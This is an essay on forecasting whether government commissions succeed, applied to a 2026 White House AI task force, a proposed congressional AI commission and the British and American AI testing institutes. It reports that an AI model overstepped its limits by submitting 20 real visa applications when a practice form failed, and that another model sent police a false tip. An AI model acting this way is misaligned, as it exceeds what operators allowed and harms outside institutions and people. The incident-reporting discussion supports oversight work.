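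Suppose that in August 2007, when Congress rewrote the privacy board's charter, a forecaster asked whether the government would at least partly adopt the new board's main recommendation by the end of August 2011. The nearest class is Tama's commissions without a crisis, with a base rate of 31%. Light's 40% is a little higher, as one would expect from his choice of cases, so the forecaster keeps 31%:

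prior odds = 0.31 / 0.69 = 0.45

The board could see classified records that any judgement of surveillance depended on, so the multiplier of 1.2 applies. Nobody had to answer its recommendations, and no other feature in the table applies:

0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54, which is a probability of 0.54 / 1.54 = 0.35

This is the chance of adoption if the board reports in time. The 60% chance of reporting would not have been unduly pessimistic in 2007, given how slowly the Chemical Safety Board and the first privacy board had started:

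0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21

By August 2009, half the time had passed and the board still had no members. If the forecaster then cut the chance of reporting in time to 15%, the forecast would fall to 5%. By January 2011, with seven months left and still no quorum, the chance was below 1%.

The answer was no, so the original forecast of 21% has a squared error of 0.21² = 0.04. A forecaster who ignored the risk of empty seats and stayed at 35% would have scored 0.12. The appointments clause therefore mattered more to this forecast than the board's access to secrets.

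### Scoring the procedure

The same calculation works for six of the eight bodies. The exceptions are the NTSB, whose published totals do not separate its first four years, and the AI commission, for which nobody has a usable count. The Chemical Safety Board is an awkward fit for a class of national security commissions, but no better fit is available. An outcome of 1 means the government at least partly adopted the body's main recommendation within four years of its founding.

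| Body | Base rate | Multipliers | Chance of reporting | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Financial crisis inquiry | 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Deficit panel | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Solarium | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Privacy board | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 |
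| Chemical Safety Board | 0.31 | 1.2 × 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.06 |

The procedure's Brier score, the average of the last column, is 0.15. A constant forecast of 40% scores 0.23, and the best constant forecast, one third, scores 0.22.

The procedure was built from the same cases it is tested on here. It includes a multiplier for findings without recommendations because of the financial crisis inquiry, and a 60% chance of reporting because two of these boards stood idle. Beating a constant on these cases therefore proves very little, although a procedure that failed to do so would be useless. A fair test requires forecasts about new bodies.

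All of the procedure's advantage comes from its low forecasts for the four failures. On the two successes, it did no better than the constant 40% forecast and gave each less than a 50% chance. If that pattern holds for new bodies, it is easier to tell from a charter that a body will struggle than that it will succeed.

The procedure still scores better than a constant forecast of 40% when the AI commission is added with a forecast of 29%. The scores are 0.20 for the procedure and 0.25 for the constant forecast if the government adopted the commission's main recommendation, and 0.14 and 0.22 if it didn't.

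The closing date has a larger effect. If the forecast closed after eight years instead of four, the privacy board would count as a success, because Congress ended bulk collection of phone records in June 2015. The boards would also have had more time to start, so suppose the forecaster had raised their chance of reporting to 90%. The procedure would then have scored 0.23 and the constant 0.26, assuming that the Chemical Safety Board achieved nothing major in its first months of work. This one changed outcome removes more than half of the procedure's advantage over the constant.

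### Dawes and the case for equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a good reason not to estimate the multipliers from data when there are so few cases, although a statistician would normally want to. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared "proper" models, whose weights best fit past data, with "improper" ones, whose weights are set by intuition, at random or by a rule such as counting every factor equally.

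In one example, Dawes used test scores, college grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings, available for only 23 of the students, had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings. A model with fitted weights reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. When Dawes put the three measures on a common scale and added them, the correlation was 0.48. Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four studies where he could compare them this way.

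Harford (2026) retells a simpler example in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. In one study, 28 of 30 couples who called themselves happy had sex more often than they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, so the frequency of sex minus the frequency of arguments predicted happiness well.

Fitted weights do badly in small samples because they partly fit accidents. Equal weights avoid this, and they usually lose little accuracy because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. Suppose that X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable. One person scores cases by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. They disagree completely about which factor matters more, but their scores have a correlation of:

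(1×2 + 2×1) / (1² + 2²) = 4/5 = 0.80

Dawes thought that people are good at choosing relevant factors but poor at combining them. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Kahneman's related point, from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, that an equally weighted formula is likely to predict new cases as well as a fitted one.

The small number of commissions is a strong reason to weight the factors equally. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights do better than equal weights only with at least 15 or 20 cases per factor. Tama's 51 cases can therefore support two or three factors, and he already used three. The six charter features plus a crisis, the creator and the breadth of the mandate make nine factors, which would need 135 to 180 commissions.

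An equally weighted checklist for the six bodies might give one point for each of these:

- a recent crisis on the subject
- an instruction to make recommendations
- members who need no Senate vote
- equal numbers from each party, or a subject that does not divide them

The 9/11 Commission gets four points and Solarium three. The financial crisis inquiry and the deficit panel get two each, and the two boards get at most two, however the last item is scored. If the forecaster gives a 50% probability to bodies with at least three points and 20% to the rest, the Brier score is 0.11. This is better than the 0.15 from the multipliers and takes much less work, but the items come from the same cases they are used to sort.

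Perfect sorting of six cases is easy to find by accident. Imagine a feature that has nothing to do with influence, assigned to each body by the toss of a coin. There is a 1 in 32 chance that it lines up perfectly with success or with failure. Someone who tried 30 such features would have a good chance of finding at least one that did:

1 − (31/32)³⁰ = 0.61

Dawes's result has two limits here. First, he measured correlation, which mostly reflects whether cases are in the right order. A checklist can rank new bodies, but the forecaster still needs a reference class to decide whether a score of three means a 30% or a 60% chance. Second, equal weights work only if the forecaster knows which way each factor points, so a factor whose direction is disputed should stay off the checklist. The direction is unclear for some charter features. Tama found more influence for commissions that the executive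 created, while Light's analysis favoured investigations led by Congress. Tama recommends narrow mandates, but Light advises investigators to embrace complexity because doing so makes their findings last.

### Features that come together

Counting correlated features separately can push a forecast too far. Suppose two features always appear together and either one justifies a multiplier of 1.5. Counting both gives 2.25, which raises a 31% forecast to 50% instead of the correct 40%. One safeguard is to use a single multiplier for each underlying cause, such as delay, disagreement or lack of access. The table in step 4 therefore gives uneven appointments and supermajority rules a single entry.

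The Chemical Safety Board's forecast may break this rule, because it multiplies by 1.2 for information rights and again for the duty to reply, both of which came from the NTSB model. Dropping one multiplier lowers the forecast only from 24% to 21%, and keeping multipliers small helps limit the effect of such mistakes.

### Founders who want a weak body

A weak charter may predict failure without causing it. A government that wants to avoid blame can create a commission with little money and a distant deadline, and then ignore it. In that case, better terms might not have helped.

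A weak charter is evidence that the founder was reluctant, but it predicts less when others can change its terms, as the victims' families helped to do for the 9/11 Commission. A forecaster who sees strong outside pressure should give less weight to a small budget or a short deadline.

Founders also can't fully control what they create. Rhett Dawson, who ran the staff of two commissions, told Tama that setting one up is like watching "a hog learning to ice-skate". Governments seem to know this. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that commissions help governments avoid blame, but governments avoid creating them when the risks of delegating to experts outweigh the benefits. If that is true elsewhere, the commissions that would have been most dangerous to their founders were never created, so they are missing from every reference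 class.

The mix of founders has changed too. By Tama's count in 2011, Congress had created 29 of the 45 national security panels founded since President Clinton took office in 1993. An older reference class with more executive panels could therefore overstate the rate for a typical new panel.

### Hindsight in the coding

Whoever codes a past charter usually knows what became of the commission. Later events can change even whether a commission is described as a response to a crisis. Robert Morgus, a senior director at Solarium, told MeriTalk that the group saw itself as a non-crisis commission when it was setting up, but that rising cyberattacks had made it more of an "urgent or crisis commission". Someone coding Solarium from later interviews could reasonably misclassify it as a crisis commission. The remedy is to use only documents from the founding and, if possible, to have them read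 by someone who doesn't know the outcome.

Light's study has a similar weakness. The strongest predictor of impact in his data is durability, which means that an investigation and its findings last long enough to influence policy. Of the highly durable investigations, 43% had a great deal of impact, compared with none of those with low durability. But nobody can observe durability when a commission is founded, and a scholar who knows that an investigation changed the law will probably judge it more durable.

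Scholars can also disagree about whether an inquiry had an impact. Light puts the investigation of the 1983 Beirut barracks bombing among those with little or no impact, while Tama credits the commission on that bombing with influencing the American withdrawal from Lebanon the next year. They may have rated different inquiries, because Light rated the main investigator of each event, which in this case could have been a congressional committee. Still, a forecaster who took a success rate from one and a list of successes from the other would be mixing two standards.

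Light's preference for commissions also depends on few cases. He judged that a quarter of the commissions on his list had a great deal of impact, against 13% of other investigations. The list has about 25 commissions, so the advantage would have disappeared if he had judged roughly three of them less generously.

### Influence after the closing date

Any closing date will miss some influence. Light's example is Representative Henry Waxman's investigation of the tobacco industry in the 1990s. Congress passed no tobacco law in the year of the hearings, but the hearings made thousands of pages of company documents public, and state lawsuits followed. About 15 years later, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority to regulate tobacco. A forecasting question that closed after four years would have resolved as no, although the hearings had plainly mattered by then.

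Leaving the question open forever is worse, because a forecast of success could then never be proved wrong. It is more practical to ask the same question with two dates and give a probability for each. The probability for the later date should be higher, partly because a new disaster has more time to occur. Dahl notes that crises bring about reform most effectively when a proposal is already on the agenda, as Hart-Rudman's was in September 2001.

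## Forecasting the US Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. Its report is due in February 2027, so it offers an early test of a forecasting procedure that has so far been based on bodies whose results were already known. The name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a 29 September executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's official name for AI.

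Trump said the Force would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and would protect the interests of all Americans, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force's report has a more concrete purpose, which Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) describes as setting out the risks and opportunities of AI and determining the federal government's responsibilities. This mandate is very broad, which counts against the Force if Tama's results apply.

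### The known terms

According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. The text does not appear to be public. This is weak evidence about the founders' motives, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts groups made up only of federal officials. It is stronger evidence that the charter doesn't promise a public report, since the White House would have had little reason to keep such a promise quiet. The Force answers to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and a private memo would satisfy a duty to report to them. A forecaster should therefore assume that publication is optional until the text shows otherwise.

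The six charter features have to come from announcements and news reports instead.

| Feature | What is known |
|---|---|
| Deadline | 120 days: 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, 12 February if counted from the charter |
| Money | No figure announced |
| Staff | No figure announced |
| Information rights | No legal power announced |
| Members | Four leaders, all serving officials; also the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks |
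| Reporting duty | To Trump and Wiles, with no known duty to publish and no known duty to reply |

The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have. The missing budget and staff figures matter less, since the procedure gives them no weight. The Force's leaders can also borrow staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

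Ferguson's seat partly makes up for the Force's lack of information rights. The FTC's own statute lets it order companies to file special reports, and since *Slaughter* the president has had more control over the agency. The Force could get some facts by asking Ferguson to demand them, though nobody has announced such a plan.

The Force's 120-day window is less than half the nine months the deficit panel had. But the Force did not have to wait for party leaders to choose members, and its members already have offices and security clearances. The work it has asked others to do may be harder to finish in time. At its first meeting it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Trump also promised that the Force would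 consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The Force seems unlikely to do all of this properly in 120 days, so some of the consultation will probably be brief.

The choice of the science council raises a problem of independence, because the council will advise on how to hold large AI companies accountable and its members include the heads of two of them, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, co-chairs it with Michael Kratsios, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*, which also lists the members. The AI commission of 2018 had a similar conflict of interest. However, because the council has private members, the Federal Advisory Committee Act should apply to it, so its charter and most of its meetings should be open to the public.

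### The accord with the companies

Five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed an accord with AI executives at the White House. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes the terms in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI committed to stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of their most advanced work. Nguyen does not list Microsoft or Amazon. The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly to set standards.

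Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord may not stay voluntary, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

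Nguyen sees the Force as the government's way of putting the accord into practice, and expects Clayton to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. The model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers and which Clayton oversaw as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Force would also issue voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needed new legal powers in case self-regulation failed.

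The comparison with brokers is useful, but it makes the accord look stronger than it is. Nguyen attributes the financial body's legitimacy to its thousands of members and to a board that includes directors from outside the industry. Federal law also requires most brokers to join such an organisation, and a government regulator supervises it. An AI company that disliked the new body's standards could leave. Nguyen recognises some of this weakness, warning that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge their own compliance. Nguyen suggests adding a national laboratory, companies that use AI in finance and health care, and public interest groups.

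The accord makes standards that the companies can accept more likely, because the Force has willing partners for them. But it makes a binding rule during 2027 less likely, because the White House has just praised self-regulation and will probably wait for it to fail before replacing it.

### Twenty visa applications

The Force's first case came from Anthropic. In a test, one of the company's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The State Department processed none of them and said the episode had not compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the incident itself, along with other unintended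 actions by its models.

The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They did not name a penalty. At the first meeting, they assigned Michael to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

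Requiring immediate disclosure does not always address the main cause of delay. In another incident, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A monitoring rule might have saved weeks, whereas requiring notice within three days of detection would have saved little time.

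The threat in the leaders' statement could also discourage reporting. Hoefer notes that investigators can learn from a candid report what failed and when engineers knew, but that the same facts would help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Congress gave the Chemical Safety Board's findings some protection from such lawsuits, but a voluntary reporting system cannot create that protection by itself. Companies that expect punishment for late reports and see no benefit in reporting have a reason to keep quiet about incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover.

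On 16 October, a day after the Force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published guidance on the same subject. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, from limiting what an agent can access to notifying the government and sharing information with the public. NIST develops technical standards and houses the US centre for testing AI.

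The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. If a hacker tricks the agent into the same action, the guidance treats the hacker's instructions as the main cause and does not count the event as a control incident. A control incident does not have to harm an outsider. The visa applications seem to fit the definition, since the operator had confined the task to a practice form. The guidance separately defines near-misses as events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. According to Hoefer, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, have also recommended that reporting systems cover near-misses.

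Without these definitions, a forecasting question about "AI incidents" would be almost impossible to settle. But the Force deserves little credit for them. Three agencies could not have written and cleared ten technical practices overnight, so most of the work must have come before the first meeting. Some related work is older than the Force. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and about plans to update the institute's guidelines on responding to incidents. If the Force later recommends such updates and the institute makes them, a simple count of adopted recommendations would include one that the Force did not bring about.

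By 5 December, 51 of the 120 days after the charter's adoption had passed. The Force's known steps, all from October, are the demand for disclosure, the charter, the request to the science council, and the assignment of work. Clayton was to lead a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, but Cairncross left the government in November. The setback is minor because the post already has a new holder, but Cairncross was one of the few officials publicly assigned to the accord.

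### A commission or a task force?

Tama's definition requires at least one private citizen, and the Force's four leaders are all serving officials. It is unclear whether Sacks counts as a private citizen. If he does, the Force meets that part of the definition, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act might also apply to it. If he holds a government post, the Force is an ordinary task force of officials, unlike Tama's 51 cases.

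Tama's commissions are also a poor match for the Force because they could only advise. The Force is supposed to coordinate agencies and set up a reporting system as well, and its members can carry out many of their own proposals. The closest earlier example is the group of officials that President Bush set up in 2004, before Congress created the privacy board.

Two of Tama's predictors seem to favour the Force, because the executive branch created it and it followed a period of alarm about AI. But the events before October 2026 may not amount to a crisis in Tama's sense. Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations mentions OpenAI incidents that compromised the technology company Hugging Face and institutions around the world. Those were serious security failures, but hard to compare with the attacks of September 2001. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, so they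 probably did not prompt the Force's creation, though someone coding the Force in 2030 might easily list them as its founding crisis.

Other AI policies of the same administration may be a better guide than national security commissions. The White House received over 10,000 public comments before writing its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which listed more than 90 federal actions. The plan had no legal force, as LexBlog's *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance* (2025) explains, but it did prompt the government's standards institute to hold a workshop on incidents. A June 2026 executive order on advanced models also stopped short of regulation. It created no licences or permits, according to a summary on Mondaq, although the White House was frustrated that developers had not consulted it about new models.

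These precedents suggest that the Force will probably produce proposals for agencies and requests to companies. They are less useful for predicting how far the administration will follow through. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* quoted former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz warning of a gap between AI policy and its implementation. He blamed the loss of skilled staff and the administration's readiness to change course when the president's views shift.

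A steering committee on the future of AI, which Congress told the Pentagon to set up in its defence act for 2026, will soon offer a useful comparison with the Force. The committee's tasks include analysing how adversaries might use artificial general intelligence. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* reproduces the terms, which require a meeting at least every three months and a report from the deputy defense secretary by 31 January 2027, one day before the Force's earlier possible deadline. The committee has a narrower subject and a reporting duty set by law, so a reader can check whether it complied. If it reports on time and the Force does not, that would be a small piece of evidence for writing deadlines into statutes.

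### Four dated questions

The forecasts below use information available on 5 December 2026. The probabilities are judgements, with the reasoning set out so that others can change the inputs.

| Question | Closing date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the White House publish a report by the Force with at least one recommendation? | 12 February 2027 | 42% |
| Will the government announce that the Force's incident-reporting system is accepting reports? | 30 June 2027 | 55% |
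| Will federal law, a final rule or an executive order require AI developers to report control incidents to the government? | 31 December 2027 | 19% |
| Will the president, an agency or Congress have at least partly adopted the Force's main recommendation? | 12 February 2029 | 58% |

**The report.** The science council's report does not count for the first question unless the Force adopts it as its own. A summary counts if it includes a recommendation. A forecaster might give the Force a 60% chance of finishing by 12 February, and a 70% chance of publishing by that date if it finishes:

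0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

The AI Action Plan is the main reason not to forecast a lower probability. Trump ordered it on 23 January 2025 with a 180-day deadline, and the White House released it on 23 July, one day late. A question that closed on the deadline would have resolved as no, so it makes sense to ask the same question again with a closing date of 30 June 2027. By then the chance of a finished report might be 90% and the chance of publication 80%, which gives a 72% chance of both.

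Michael can open a voluntary reporting system without a new law, and the agencies behind the October guidance have already offered channels for sharing information. Both are reasons to go above 55%. But the Pentagon could run the system quietly with a few companies, in which case the question would resolve as no. The existing channels do not count by themselves, because if they did, the answer would already be close to yes.

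Even a yes would show only that the system exists. A follow-up question should be whether the government will have published the number of reports by the end of 2027. Nothing prevents it from doing so, but I would be surprised if it did.

**A binding duty to report.** For the third question, state laws do not count, and neither does a one-off FTC demand to a single company. The duty must cover incidents in which the model itself caused the problem, since rules on ordinary hacking already exist. Suppose that Congress has a 12% chance of enacting such a duty by the end of 2027, and that the executive branch has an 8% chance of imposing one alone. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is:

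1 − (0.88 × 0.92) = 0.19

The executive figure is low because the White House prefers voluntary commitments and because rules take time, as the Chemical Safety Board's reporting rule did. Congress is more likely to use the annual defence act, as it did for many of Solarium's proposals. But presidents often sign that act in late December, so a short delay could push a successful provision past the closing date. A serious accident would change this forecast more than anything in the Force's charter. The procedure multiplies the odds by 3 after a new disaster, which would raise the forecast from 19% to about 41%.

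**Adoption.** The last question gives the government two years from the expected report, like Tama's test. If the alarm of 2026 counts as a crisis, the base rate is 50%, and otherwise it is 31%. The procedure normally multiplies the odds by 1.5 when officials have seats. Here almost every member is an official who works for the person most likely to adopt the proposals, so a multiplier of 3 seems fairer. With an 85% chance that the Force publishes recommendations early enough to matter, the two forecasts are:

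with a crisis: odds of 1 × 3 = 3, a probability of 0.75; 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64

without one: odds of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, a probability of 0.57; 0.57 × 0.85 = 0.49

Giving the crisis reading a weight of 60% produces the 58% in the table.

This is the highest of the four forecasts and the least informative. Officials seldom recommend what they know the president will reject, so a yes may show only that the Force recommended something the White House already wanted. The third question is a better test of whether the Force changed what companies have to do, though a law could pass without the Force's help.

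Two developments before February should change the first forecast. If the science council approves its report in public by mid-January, the chance of on-time publication might rise to 60%. If the White House announces an extension, it should fall below 5%. The release of the charter would also be informative, especially if the charter includes a duty to publish.

### The case for a congressional commission

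Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary who now works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to found a separate body. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argues that industries do not normally lobby for their own regulation, so the warnings from AI developers should end the debate about whether the government needs to act. She thinks the remaining question is how it should act, and that a bipartisan commission could answer this faster than Congress could alone.

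Her commission would answer four questions:

- what the federal government's role is, and which capabilities it needs to build
- what developers and users of AI are responsible for, and how to enforce this
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information about risks
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

The Force's members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. It would issue its first report within six months. Baird wants Congress to take some steps without waiting for that report, such as requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies.

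The proposal would fix several weaknesses of the Force. A statute would be public, outsiders would have seats, and the recommendations would go to lawmakers. The committee leaders could write those recommendations into bills themselves, as Solarium's legislators did.

Baird's historical examples are less encouraging than she suggests, because both came late. The Aspin-Brown Commission, which she cites as a response to the end of the Cold War, reported more than six years after the Berlin Wall fell. Congress created the 9/11 Commission, her other example, more than a year after the attacks.

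Baird's best example of speed was a private task force rather than a government commission. The Markle Foundation, which she led, convened it in April 2002 to work out how intelligence agencies could share information while protecting civil liberties. The task force produced a plan in six months, and Baird writes that agencies began to use it before the 9/11 Commission took up its ideas. She has an obvious interest in that account. If her account is right, it suggests that a private group could start work on AI immediately and hand its results to a commission later.

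Six months would be difficult for an official body, since a new commission can spend that long just setting up. Baird wrote on 23 October 2026 that the new Congress should be ready to act by spring. Even if Congress had founded the commission that day, a report after six months would have arrived in late April. A law signed at the end of January 2027 would mean a report at the end of July at the earliest. Counting the deadline from the commission's first meeting would be more realistic, but would delay the report further.

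Baird's article contains no draft bill, so it lacks the clauses that would be most useful to a forecaster. It does not settle who would appoint the members, how many votes a report would need, or whether the commission could compel companies to provide evidence. That power matters more here than it did for Solarium, because the companies hold many of the facts about their most advanced models.

### Prospects in the new Congress

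Congress created 174 commissions from 1989 to 2025, by the Congressional Research Service's count, or about nine in each two-year Congress. The procedure is familiar, but that rate doesn't mean that any particular proposal is likely to pass, because members propose many more commissions than Congress creates.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. That makes a commission independent of the White House more attractive to the majority, but probably less attractive to the president, who would normally have to sign the law. Trump can also argue that the Force already does this work. Victims' families overcame similar resistance to the 9/11 Commission, but no group has comparable standing on AI.

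A president might nevertheless accept a commission as a politically easier alternative to regulation. Miller and Reeves suggest that appointing a commission makes a president look active, and signing a bill that creates one might do the same. The defence act, which produced both of the 2018 technology commissions, is again the most likely bill to include one, since a president is unlikely to veto the act over an advisory panel.

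The larger obstacle may be competition from other bills. A new majority that wants to regulate AI could hold hearings and legislate directly, and either chamber could set up a select committee without the president's signature. A reasonable forecast is a 15% chance that a law creates a bipartisan commission on AI risk by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance by 3 January 2029, when the Congress ends. A commission counts only if it has outside members and is required to make recommendations.

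If Congress creates the US Super Intelligence Force, its influence will depend heavily on terms nobody has written yet. The forecasting question is whether Congress or the president would at least partly adopt its main recommendation within four years of its founding. All three versions below start from the 40% base rate for a congressional commission after a crisis and assume a 95% chance that it reports in time.

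| Version | Multipliers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators with seats, little party division, and power to compel evidence | 1.5 × 1.2 | 52% |
| The parties divide over AI, or the voting rule makes agreement unlikely | 0.6 | 27% |
| Congress passes its main AI law before the report arrives | 0.3 | 16% |

Weighting these at 35%, 35% and 30% gives:

(0.35 × 0.52) + (0.35 × 0.27) + (0.30 × 0.16) = 0.32

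The third version deserves substantial weight because the financial crisis inquiry ended that way. Baird's plan to act on some measures at once and leave the rest to the commission could avoid that outcome if Congress were still willing to pass a second law. All three forecasts would be lower without a crisis as the starting point.

The chance that Congress both creates the commission by January 2029 and later adopts its main recommendation is about 0.25 × 0.32, or 8%. Once a bill exists, forecasters should use its text instead of these weights. If the bill counts the deadline from the first meeting and requires the commission to send interim findings to the committees drafting AI laws, that would be a good reason to move weight from the third version to the first.

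## Forecasting the British and American AI testing institutes

A congressional commission on AI would need information that the companies hold. Two permanent government bodies already get such information without the legal power to demand it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) both began in November 2023. They test advanced AI models, sometimes before public release, with the developers' consent, which a developer can refuse or withdraw.

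### The founding terms

The British institute grew out of a task force that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. The American one started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. The wiki article *US AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's first budget and early agreements.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| First mandate | Test advanced models, do safety research, share information | Develop tests and standards for AI safety |
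| First money | £100 million for the task force | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical experts by October 2026 | No comparable figure |
| Reporting line | Task force to the prime minister and technology secretary; institute inside the science department | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Access to models | Promises from the leading companies | Voluntary agreements, the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 |

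Britain's £100 million was worth about $125 million at the time, roughly 12 times the American budget. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because the British sum was not an annual budget and the task force also had to help Britain adopt AI. But the institute remained well funded compared with similar bodies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

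As of early December 2026, neither body had a legal right of access to models. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of such a right among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. In the United States, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. The closest either country came to granting a right of access was President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results but did not entitle the government to the models themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

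### What the procedure would have predicted

Suppose that in November 2023 a forecaster asked whether each body's findings would lead a company to change what it did within three years. No disaster had prompted either government, so the base rate is 31%. No seat on either body needed a Senate vote, so the chance of starting work in time is 95%. The procedure has no multiplier for lacking a right to information, but the accident boards' record points to one well below 1, say 0.6:

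0.31/0.69 × 0.6 = 0.27, which is a probability of 0.21; 0.21 × 0.95 = 0.20

Both bodies get the same 20%, because the procedure gives no weight to budget or staff.

If fixing a flaw counts as a change, that forecast was badly wrong: it gave a 20% chance to something that happened, for a squared error of 0.64. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security holes in its ChatGPT Agent product, which the company closed within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to fixes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities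 in tests before release.

The procedure failed here because its base rate comes from proposals that politicians often had reasons to resist. A company that invites testers in usually wants to hear about security holes, and fixing one takes little effort. The accident boards would have been a better reference class, since recipients acted acceptably on more than 80% of the recommendations those boards closed. Starting from 80% and keeping the 95% chance of a timely start gives a forecast of 76% and an error of 0.06. This correction relies on hindsight, but a forecaster could have worked out in 2023 that companies would welcome this kind of finding.

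Delaying a release is much more expensive, because a rival may launch first. There is no well-documented case of a company delaying or cancelling a model because of a finding by either institute, so the 20% forecast that this would happen has a squared error of only 0.04. The Commons committee draws the same distinction when it warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action if a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe.

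Governments have limited releases, but apparently for other reasons. In July 2026 the White House began deciding which organisations could use the newest models, and it asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. CAISI's tests may have influenced the request privately, but no public evidence connects them, so a forecaster should not count the request as a success for the centre.

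### Research, tools and policy

Much of what the institutes produce is research and guidance, which can be influential without changing any particular decision. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including in the United States, use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect. The institute therefore influences how others test models, but a company can run the same tests and release the model regardless of the results.

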